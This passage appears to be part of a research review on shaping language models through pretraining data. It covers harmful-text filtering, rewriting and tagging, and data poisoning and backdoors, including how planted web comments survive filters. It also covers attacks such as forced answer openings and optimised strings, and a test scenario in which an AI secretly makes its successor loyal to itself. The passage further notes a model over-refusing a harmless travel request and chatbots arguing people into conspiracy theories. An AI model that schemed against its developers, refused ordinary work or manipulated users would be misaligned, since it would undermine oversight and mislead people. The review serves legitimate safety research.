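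The classifier's results on a real crawl would probably be worse. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the scores measure agreement with another imperfect classifier. The researchers had also removed most of the safe pages from the data. Only about one page in 500 is hateful in a real crawl, so harmless pages would make up a larger share of those the classifier flags.

On a separate set of short texts that OpenAI published, HarmFormer found 84 percent of the toxic ones, compared with 55 percent for the Perspective API. But only 64 percent of the texts HarmFormer flagged were toxic, compared with 82 percent for Perspective. A developer who switched from Perspective to HarmFormer would remove more toxic text but also more non-toxic text.

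Larger classifiers can recognise some kinds of context. Jiao and colleagues tested whether various tools could find the few unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, then made the task harder by adding conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. WildGuard, a language model trained for moderation, scored 0.83 out of 1 before the refusals were added and 0.82 after. A method that looks for training examples with similar effects on the model fell from 0.70 to 0.52, because it often mistook refusals for unsafe answers. WildGuard has about 7 billion parameters, so running it on every page of a web crawl would take far more compute than the filters developers normally use.

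Mendu and colleagues left training a model on HarmFormer-filtered text to future work, so it is unknown whether removing toxic pages but keeping topical ones would preserve a model's ability to recognise abuse. Developers can also keep the toxic pages and label or rewrite them.

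## What can be done with harmful text other than deleting it?

Suppose a crawler saves a page from an online photo archive titled "Postcard of Lynching in Duluth, Minnesota". The photograph dates from 1920. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, a third is on the ground, and postcards of lynchings were once popular souvenirs in the United States. A filter for violent or hateful text might delete the page, and the history would go with it. A developer has at least four alternatives:

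1. Rewrite the page so that the facts come with an explanation of why the lynchings were wrong.
2. Keep the page but insert a special marker, or tag, that the model learns to associate with harmful text.
3. Turn the page into an example of refusal. Someone asks for a joke to print on the postcard, and an assistant declines, explains why and offers to describe the history instead.
4. Leave the page alone and add many better documents, such as biographies of the victims and histories of the campaign against lynching.

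Some developers still rely on deletion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing or redacting sexual material and personal information before pretraining a language model, and leaving the rest of the safety work to post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined the first three alternatives, and the postcard page is one of their examples.

### Rating and rewriting

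The team had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and give a short reason for each rating. They then trained a small classifier on 10,000 labelled examples and had Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, rate pages using the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Each page received the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

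The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then rewrote the pages that scored from 1 to 3. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the material is sensitive and make every sentence harmless when read on its own. The twelve prompts covered formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and the model produced over 100 billion tokens.

The postcard page became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, connected to racism. The original page had no such explanation. But the opening lines of the new version replace 1920 with "a long time ago", leave out Duluth and describe people hanging from trees. The original doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a light pole.

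Pages that scored 4 or 5 became the refusal examples. In each one, a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations to vary the examples. Llama also turned these conversations into articles that the team calls moral education. An article based on the postcard request might explain why people shouldn't treat violence as entertainment.

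### Tags and SafeBeam

For the tagging step, the team inserted a special token at random positions in harmful text, so that it made up 5 percent of the text's length. A 200-token version of the postcard page would contain about ten of these tags. Safe text never contains the tag, so the model learns to predict it only where the surrounding text is harmful.

Software can then use the model's own predictions to steer what it writes. Maini and colleagues call their method SafeBeam:

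1. The software keeps several possible continuations of the prompt at once.
2. It extends each of them with several likely next tokens.
3. For every extended version, it calculates the probability that the tag would come next.
4. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
5. It keeps the likeliest of the remaining versions and repeats the process.

If someone asks for a joke about the postcard, the tag might have a 20 percent chance of following a mocking continuation and a 1 percent chance of following a critical one. SafeBeam would probably discard the mocking continuation, even if the model would otherwise have ranked it higher. But the cut-off is relative, so SafeBeam discards half of the continuations even when all of them are harmless, and keeps half even when all of them are harmful.

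### What each step added

The team tested the recipe on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model had the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusal. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, because earlier work had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table, with figures from Maini and colleagues, shows how often harmful requests succeeded at each stage:

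| Model | After pretraining | After instruction training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The models showed almost no difference right after instruction training. Training on the mathematics problems then undid most of the ordinary model's refusal training, while the model with the full recipe and SafeBeam kept most of its resistance.

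To find out which steps mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and measured the success rate after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 23.0% |
| Tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. According to the researchers, a model that has never encountered harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Their filter was strict enough to remove even pages with a score of 1, so the result is evidence against removing everything sensitive, but it doesn't show that removing only the worst pages would do harm. The next three steps also left out the original harmful pages, but replaced them with something else.

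In Maini and colleagues' figures, the tags and SafeBeam lowered the success rate the most, by 14.7 points. Rewriting lowered it by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 2.1, yet the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. Its text gives the success rate after the moral education step as 20.0 percent instead of 23.0, but even then moral education would have helped less than rewriting or refusals.

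Tags seem to work best when they are in the data from the start. After the mathematics problems, the success rate was about 30 percent for a model that had ordinary pretraining and tags only in instruction training, compared with about 8 percent for a model with tags in pretraining. The 8 percent figure matches the result for the full recipe, so some of the gap may come from the rewritten pages and refusals.

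### When to introduce the safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same recipe and model size to study timing. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. It began with only safe pages, and the rewritten text, refusals and tags entered at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

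| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusals | little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the safety data was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier result for strict filtering. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns what to refuse. SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the tag, and a model trained with the tags from the beginning gets more practice at predicting them. The experiments don't test either explanation directly.

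An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the comparison reflects both timing and amount. But starting at 0 percent wasn't always best, so the amount can't be all that mattered.

The safety data didn't reduce general ability. The model trained with it from the start averaged 37.2 percent on seven tests, compared with 36.1 percent for the model trained only on safe pages. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they scored 12.7 and 6.0 percent, respectively. Rewriting may therefore preserve facts that strict filtering removes, even if it garbles some of them.

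### Judging the text every hundred words

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour from entirely safe text. To show this, they invented a small world of drugs and their effects. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B counts as harmful.

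Researchers removed every sentence that went from a harmful effect back to its cause, then trained a small model on the rest. The model could still work back from effect to cause. When the researchers forced the first word of its answer, it gave the harmful information 30.6 percent of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2 percent of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

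Rewriting did worse than filtering here, with rates of 43.0 and 62.0 percent. The rewritten sentences described the harmful effect as dangerous, but they probably still linked it to the drug, which is the information an attacker wants. Rewriting suits a page like the postcard, where the danger lies in the attitude, much better than it suits instructions for causing harm.

As an alternative to deletion, the researchers insert regular safety reflections into the text. They split each document into segments of up to 100 words, use a 600-million-parameter classifier to assess each segment, and insert the assessment directly after it. The postcard caption, for example, might be followed by a note that it is unsafe because it is violent, and then by an end-of-text token. The model learns to write such assessments of its own output and to stop after an unfavourable one. In the invented world, filtering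 combined with reflections lowered the two rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, and accuracy on permitted questions was 75.0 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They attacked them by writing the first few characters of a compliant answer, or by adding a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal. The table shows how often the models complied:

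| Where the reflections appeared | Forced opening | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Reflections in pretraining did not help without it, but they more than halved the remaining failures when both stages used the same format.

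The reflection method also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. After fine-tuning on a customer's data that included harmful examples, the model complied with 79.5 percent of harmful requests. It complied with 7.0 percent when the developer added a few safety examples to that data and made every answer begin with a reflection. Reflections therefore offer little protection for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

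### Outweighing bad examples with good ones

For the postcard, the fourth alternative would mean adding text that condemns lynching. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They suspected that a model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way when addressed as an AI.

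One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two kept all the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. In many of the good examples, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it.

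The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for about two thirds of the scenarios and kept the rest as new topics. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

| Text about AI | New topics, base model | Main topics, base model | Main topics, after post-training |
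|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.6% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 21.7% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad behaviour added | 40.1% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Good behaviour added | 5.9% | 9.2% | 13.2% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and more of the benefit lasted through post-training. The advantage over the unchanged model shrank from 35.5 to 21.7 points, so about 60 percent of it remained, compared with only about 30 percent of the advantage from removal. Doing both gave 15.6 percent after post-training, no better than adding good examples alone.

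The model with added bad examples became safer than the unchanged one after post-training, much like the models trained on 4chan posts. But this depended on timing. When the bad examples came only at the very end of base training, the rate after post-training was 45.7 percent. Good examples still worked when they came late, with a final rate of 15.2 percent using about a tenth as much synthetic text.

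The size of these effects should be interpreted cautiously. A model that guessed or always picked the first option would choose the harmful action half the time, so the unchanged base model's 44.7 percent may partly reflect confusion. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. The synthetic documents closely matched the test, with about 2,800 good examples for each of the main scenarios. Stories about kind AI characters worked much less well. OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, trained without these documents, scored 15.2 percent after its usual post-training. The added text also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

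Results from models closer to commercial products are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens from the same collection of documents, then trained it to reason, without any safety training. The good and bad documents still led to different answers on the original multiple-choice questions, though the gap was smaller. They made no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better.

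Later training can also easily override the added text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked, so questioning it wouldn't have revealed the change.

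### The costs of rewriting

Preparing the Safety Pretraining corpus may have taken more compute than training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. At about two operations per parameter for each token, rating all 600 billion tokens with Qwen would take about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and writing 100 billion tokens with Llama would take another 1.6 × 10²¹. Training the model on 600 billion tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, the preparation would add less than 3 percent to the training compute. Safety reflections need only a small classifier and a few extra tokens per segment.

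Another drawback is excessive refusal. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but Li and colleagues later tested the released model and saw it refuse to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. The model gave helpful answers to 88.7 percent of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7 percent for a model with standard pretraining, though the two also had different post-training. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), rewriting the responses in influential training examples changed a model's refusals more reliably than deleting or repeating those examples, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

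Errors are harder to measure. People can check only a tiny fraction of 100 billion rewritten tokens, and a model learns a mistake like the trees in the postcard conversation the same way it learns a fact.

Rewriting can also narrow the range of voices in a corpus. Llama could rewrite both a survivor's testimony and a page in African American English in its own style, keeping the subject but losing the author's words. None of these experiments measured that loss. Added text carries a similar risk, because somebody has to decide what good behaviour looks like. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns against training on "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco" and recommends including more ethical traditions from other cultures. Tags and reflections keep the author's words, but if the classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, they could teach the model to avoid that dialect.

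## What happens when a model trains on false or conspiratorial text?

What a model learns about a subject depends heavily on what most of the text about that subject claims.

On exam subjects, most of the text is right. Mohri and colleagues, who argue that large enough models do best on unfiltered text, checked whether Common Crawl contains enough falsehood to undermine that conclusion. They took questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam and searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords. The language model GPT-5 mini then judged whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question:

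| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. Mohri and colleagues call this a "very brief study" and acknowledge that Common Crawl also contains conspiracy theories.

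Exam questions are a favourable test because examiners choose ones with settled answers, which teachers and encyclopedias also cover at length. But if someone starts a false rumour about a scandal at a small bicycle-parts company, nobody else may ever write about it, and then every page on the subject is wrong. An average score on exam questions doesn't measure how many such subjects there are.

### How much of the text has to be false

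Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text directly. They further trained pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a true version (the capital of France is Paris) and a plausible false one (the capital is Marseille). Both versions appeared in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

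| Share of the text that was false | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, usually between 25 and 35 percent, so false text mainly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than making the models more hesitant. A model's preference for the true answer could hold steady for a long time and then flip within a few checkpoints.

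These shares refer to text about the 52 facts, not to a whole web corpus. They are roughly comparable to the exam count, where 0 to 8 percent of the pages that took a side refuted the right answer. That is below the lowest share Churina and colleagues tested, and even that share produced few false answers. But their false documents all repeated the same error, while web pages can get a fact wrong in many ways.

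Some of the false documents were arguably true. In one pair, the false version has hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck, but its sample news report describes a street hockey tournament, where players often use a ball.

### The arson story

Real misinformation often combines a wrong number with a misleading story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

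In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of the extra training text. They trained three models on each version and gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests |
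|---|---|
| Original posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The three models trained on the original posts made the false claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers each. Ten of the twelve requests didn't mention arson, yet the answers to them contained 13 of the 15 false claims. Public briefings had the highest rate, with the claim in seven of nine.

Seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers.

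Tian and Rizoiu tested whether the number or the wording caused the model to repeat the false story by writing new training passages that changed one at a time. After training on passages about "arrests for arson", the model made the false claim in 58 percent of answers when the number given was 24, and in 67 percent when it was 183. It never made the claim after training on passages that correctly described charges, even with the wrong number. The false story came from the wording, so a fact-checker who corrected only the number would not have removed it.

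The wrong number, 183, also caused other errors. The researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training continued, models trained on the original posts almost stopped answering exactly 183, but wrong results on these checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

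The posts explain only part of that. Models trained on neutral text got 68 of the 96 checks wrong, often by giving the number as 133. Those trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong. None of the models gave the true number at the end of training.

### Right answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also used a game to test whether a false fact affects decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that gave the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a matched copy of each model on the same statements with the true capitals.

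The game has eight cards naming cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among a particular four cards. Every card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern best matches the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so the program can tolerate one wrong answer.

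The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. The direct test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two capitals as the end of a sentence.

| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test | Game picks false capital, true → false training | Game picks true capital, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
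| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |

In the direct test, the models almost always preferred the false capital, but their answers in the game led to it much less often. They may have learned to complete a particular kind of sentence more than they learned a new fact about France. Gemma's answers led to the true capital 26.4 points less often, but to the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the drop came from answers that led to other cities, which can happen when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

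A correct direct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one. The direct test counted the answers as correct both before and after training on the false statements, even though the true capital had gone from about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one to only about 1.2 times as probable.

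Later training on the truth corrected the models' direct answers but not always their decisions. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96 percent of the time. But their answers in the game led to the true capital only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. For models that received the same correction without any false training, the figure was 88.4 percent. The models trained on false statements answered yes about half the time regardless of the question, so they seem to have lost the ability to answer such questions rather than returned to the false capital.

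That result comes from three runs with one kind of model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the figure after correction was 82.7 percent.

General exams such as MMLU would not show most of this damage. Qwen3.5 scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU after training on false capitals than it did before, but only 0.3 points lower than a copy trained on true ones, so most of the drop came from the extra training itself.

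### False facts and wider misbehaviour

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one field can make it behave badly in others. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether harmless falsehoods can have the same effect. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

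The researchers then asked the models unrelated questions and had automated judges identify misaligned answers, meaning harmful answers that a developer wouldn't want. Training on the mildest errors in mathematics led to 4 percent of answers being misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the most extreme errors. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned more probability to the right answers on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the wider misbehaviour. A model that learns to state a wrong answer while assigning more probability to the right one may be learning to be dishonest in general.

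They tested this explanation by teaching the models false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. One set of training answers simply asserted the false event, while the other described a coherent world in which it had happened. The coherent version changed the models' internal representation of the fact more deeply but led to less misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 events. Across the events, the more strongly a model still represented the true version, the more it misbehaved.

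Safety filters missed nearly all of the false text. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of the false datasets, compared with at least 76 percent of those in datasets of openly bad medical or financial advice.

This research concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that false web pages in pretraining data make a model misbehave. A model at the start of pretraining has learned nothing yet that a false page could contradict. The results suggest a difficult trade-off for a developer who updates a finished model, because the model is more likely to learn a convincing falsehood as fact, but an unconvincing one may do more damage to its general behaviour.

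### Planted text

People can also deliberately put false text online in the hope that developers will train on it. Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), replaced 0.001 percent of a corpus's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more harmful medical text than models trained on the clean corpus. In FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, that share would be 150 million tokens.

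*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or corpus. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An invented trigger doesn't appear on ordinary web pages, whereas a false medical claim has to compete with accurate pages on the subject. The finding therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about a vaccine.

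Planted text also has to survive the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in web page comments would survive. They ran stored copies of pages from Common Crawl through the Olmo 3 pipeline, so they didn't put anything on live sites.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
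| The page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| It passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| It passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

An estimated 0.13 percent of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in the finished Olmo 3 corpus. The quality classifier scores the whole page, so a false comment can pass along with a good article. The estimate may be too high, because some sites with comments block automated or anonymous posts, and it may not apply to other developers, who use different filters.

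Graf and colleagues planted short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in web text and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on it. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured company a higher probability than its rival in new sentences, where about 50 percent means no preference. Finally, they gave the models ordinary instruction training without any planted text.

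| Parameters | Clean | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted | Clean, after instruction training | 0.1% planted, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before instruction training, even the smallest share of planted text changed the largest model's preference by 11.2 points. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted tokens. For the largest model, 0.001 percent was about 520,000 tokens, enough to repeat the 40 short texts more than 200 times.

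Instruction training weakened the effect, especially in larger models. With 0.1 percent planted text, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift and the largest about 14 percent. That is reassuring for finished assistants, but even the largest model tested was small, and the shift was in a preference between companies rather than belief in a false fact. Instruction training may also have hidden the preference without removing it, as post-training can do with other behaviour.

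Developers could reduce the risk by separating comments from the main text and filtering the comments more strictly. They could also compare captures of the same page over time and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Rewriting the corpus with a language model is less reliable, since about two thirds of the planted claims remained afterward.

### Which conspiracy beliefs models endorse

Conspiracy theories are harder to study than false statements about capital cities because they often combine true statements with an unsupported explanation. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) had four downloadable models rate statements from psychological surveys of conspiracy beliefs from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average ratings showed mild agreement that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4),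 but disagreement with statements about aliens and UFOs (2.2).

For five statements, the researchers also had average ratings from an earlier survey of people, converted to the same scale. Three of them show how mixed the comparison is:

| Statement | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many very important events | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence political decisions | 3.6 | 3.0 |
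| Seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities | 2.9 | 3.8 |

A person can agree with the first statement without being a conspiracy theorist. The models also agreed moderately with statements about the value of open-minded thinking, so they may simply tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

The survey can't show where these attitudes come from, because all the models had gone through post-training. A version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed agreed more with the conspiratorial statements, which suggests that post-training suppresses some of this agreement. Corso and colleagues speculate that developers train models to reject specific theories, such as those about UFOs, but pay less attention to general suspicion.

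In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make misleading text sound more journalistic, using 50 excerpts from conspiracy articles and 50 claims that fact-checkers had found false. The models complied without objection for 40.3 percent of the excerpts and 19.7 percent of the claims. A filter or safeguard that looks for known false claims may therefore miss text that mainly insinuates.

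No published experiment appears to have tested how much of this comes from pretraining by removing conspiratorial text from a full pretraining corpus and comparing the resulting models. The closest is the "brain rot" study, which further trained already-trained models on junk text that was only partly conspiracy theories. By analogy with toxic text, removing conspiracy theories might make a model less likely to repeat them but also worse at recognising and rebutting them.

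### Instructions and training data

Instructions can change what a model says about conspiracy theories. When Corso and colleagues added a list of conspiratorial beliefs to the prompt, average agreement with conspiratorial statements rose above 4.5 out of 5. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the training data can't explain the increase.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how such instructions affect the people who talk to a model. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for the theory or against it. The table shows how much people's belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100:

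| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The same models could argue people into a conspiracy theory or out of it. GPT-4o's usual safeguards made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to use accurate claims reduced the amount by which it raised belief in the theories by almost two thirds. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Costello and colleagues didn't change any training data, so the experiments can't show whether this behaviour comes from GPT-5.2's pretraining corpus or its post-training.

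A chatbot can mislead people by choosing true statements and leaving out the context, and removing false pages from its training corpus wouldn't take away that ability. Even in the conversations where GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. But in the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

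*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared models given a false fact only in the prompt with models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. When the prompted models went along with the fact, they almost always named the prompt as the source. The trained models more often stated the fact as their own knowledge and were more likely to stick to it when challenged. A user or developer can remove a false instruction from a prompt, but a false fact learned in training affects every conversation on the subject and carries no sign of its source.

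### Who decides what is misleading?

To remove false text, a developer needs a person or a model to decide what is false. In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then train a new model on the result. Musk said he wanted to do this because existing models had learned from too much garbage.

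The bushfire experiment gives this plan some support. Training on corrected posts led to far fewer false claims than training on the originals, and the corrected posts kept the subject in the corpus. Rewriting could also help with topics where most pages are wrong, a problem that more web text wouldn't fix. Every developer already decides what its models learn when it chooses a blocklist or the good examples for a quality classifier.

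But Grok itself learned from a scraped corpus. If most pages on a subject are wrong, Grok may have learned the false version and could change the few accurate pages to match it. The next model would then train on text with no trace of the disagreement, whereas the open web would still include the accurate pages.

The plan also gives one company's owner great influence over what counts as an error. Musk asked users to suggest statements for Grok's training that were politically incorrect but true, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The same objection applies to any developer that rewrites disputed material to fit its own views.

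Conspiracy theories are especially hard to judge because some turn out to be true. Bates and colleagues cite Watergate and mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. A model that rewrote early reports of either to match the official account would have deleted accurate information. Bates and colleagues also note that researchers have no agreed definition of a conspiracy theory. Their collection includes articles about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak in Wuhan, a question on which US intelligence agencies have disagreed. When two of the researchers independently labelled the kinds of conspiratorial reasoning in 31 excerpts, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

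A developer could keep the original text of disputed claims and label it with its source and date. A model could then learn that a claim about arson arrests came from Facebook posts in January 2020 and that a police update gave a different account. Quality labels have already helped models trained on mathematics and code. Labelling text for accuracy would require someone to decide whether each claim is true, as deletion and rewriting do, but recording its source and date would not.

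## Does filtering out dangerous knowledge keep models from having it?

Pruning should work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Even if every insult is removed from a corpus, a model can still put one together from ordinary words. But it can't work out the spoke tension that a manufacturer recommends for a particular rim unless the training data contains that number, perhaps in only a few documents, or something it follows from.

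Experiments on filtering training data appear to conflict. Removing toxic or generally harmful text has sometimes left models no safer after post-training, as the 4chan and Safety Pretraining studies found. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models from Safety Pretraining and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. Their own models, trained without material related to biological weapons, did resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because precise technical knowledge, unlike bad behaviour, comes from a small set of documents, so models trained without those documents lack it.

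They offer this as a hypothesis, and the distinction may not be so clear. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics. A narrow topic may overlap too much with the documents that stay in the corpus.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages, and the first does most of the work:

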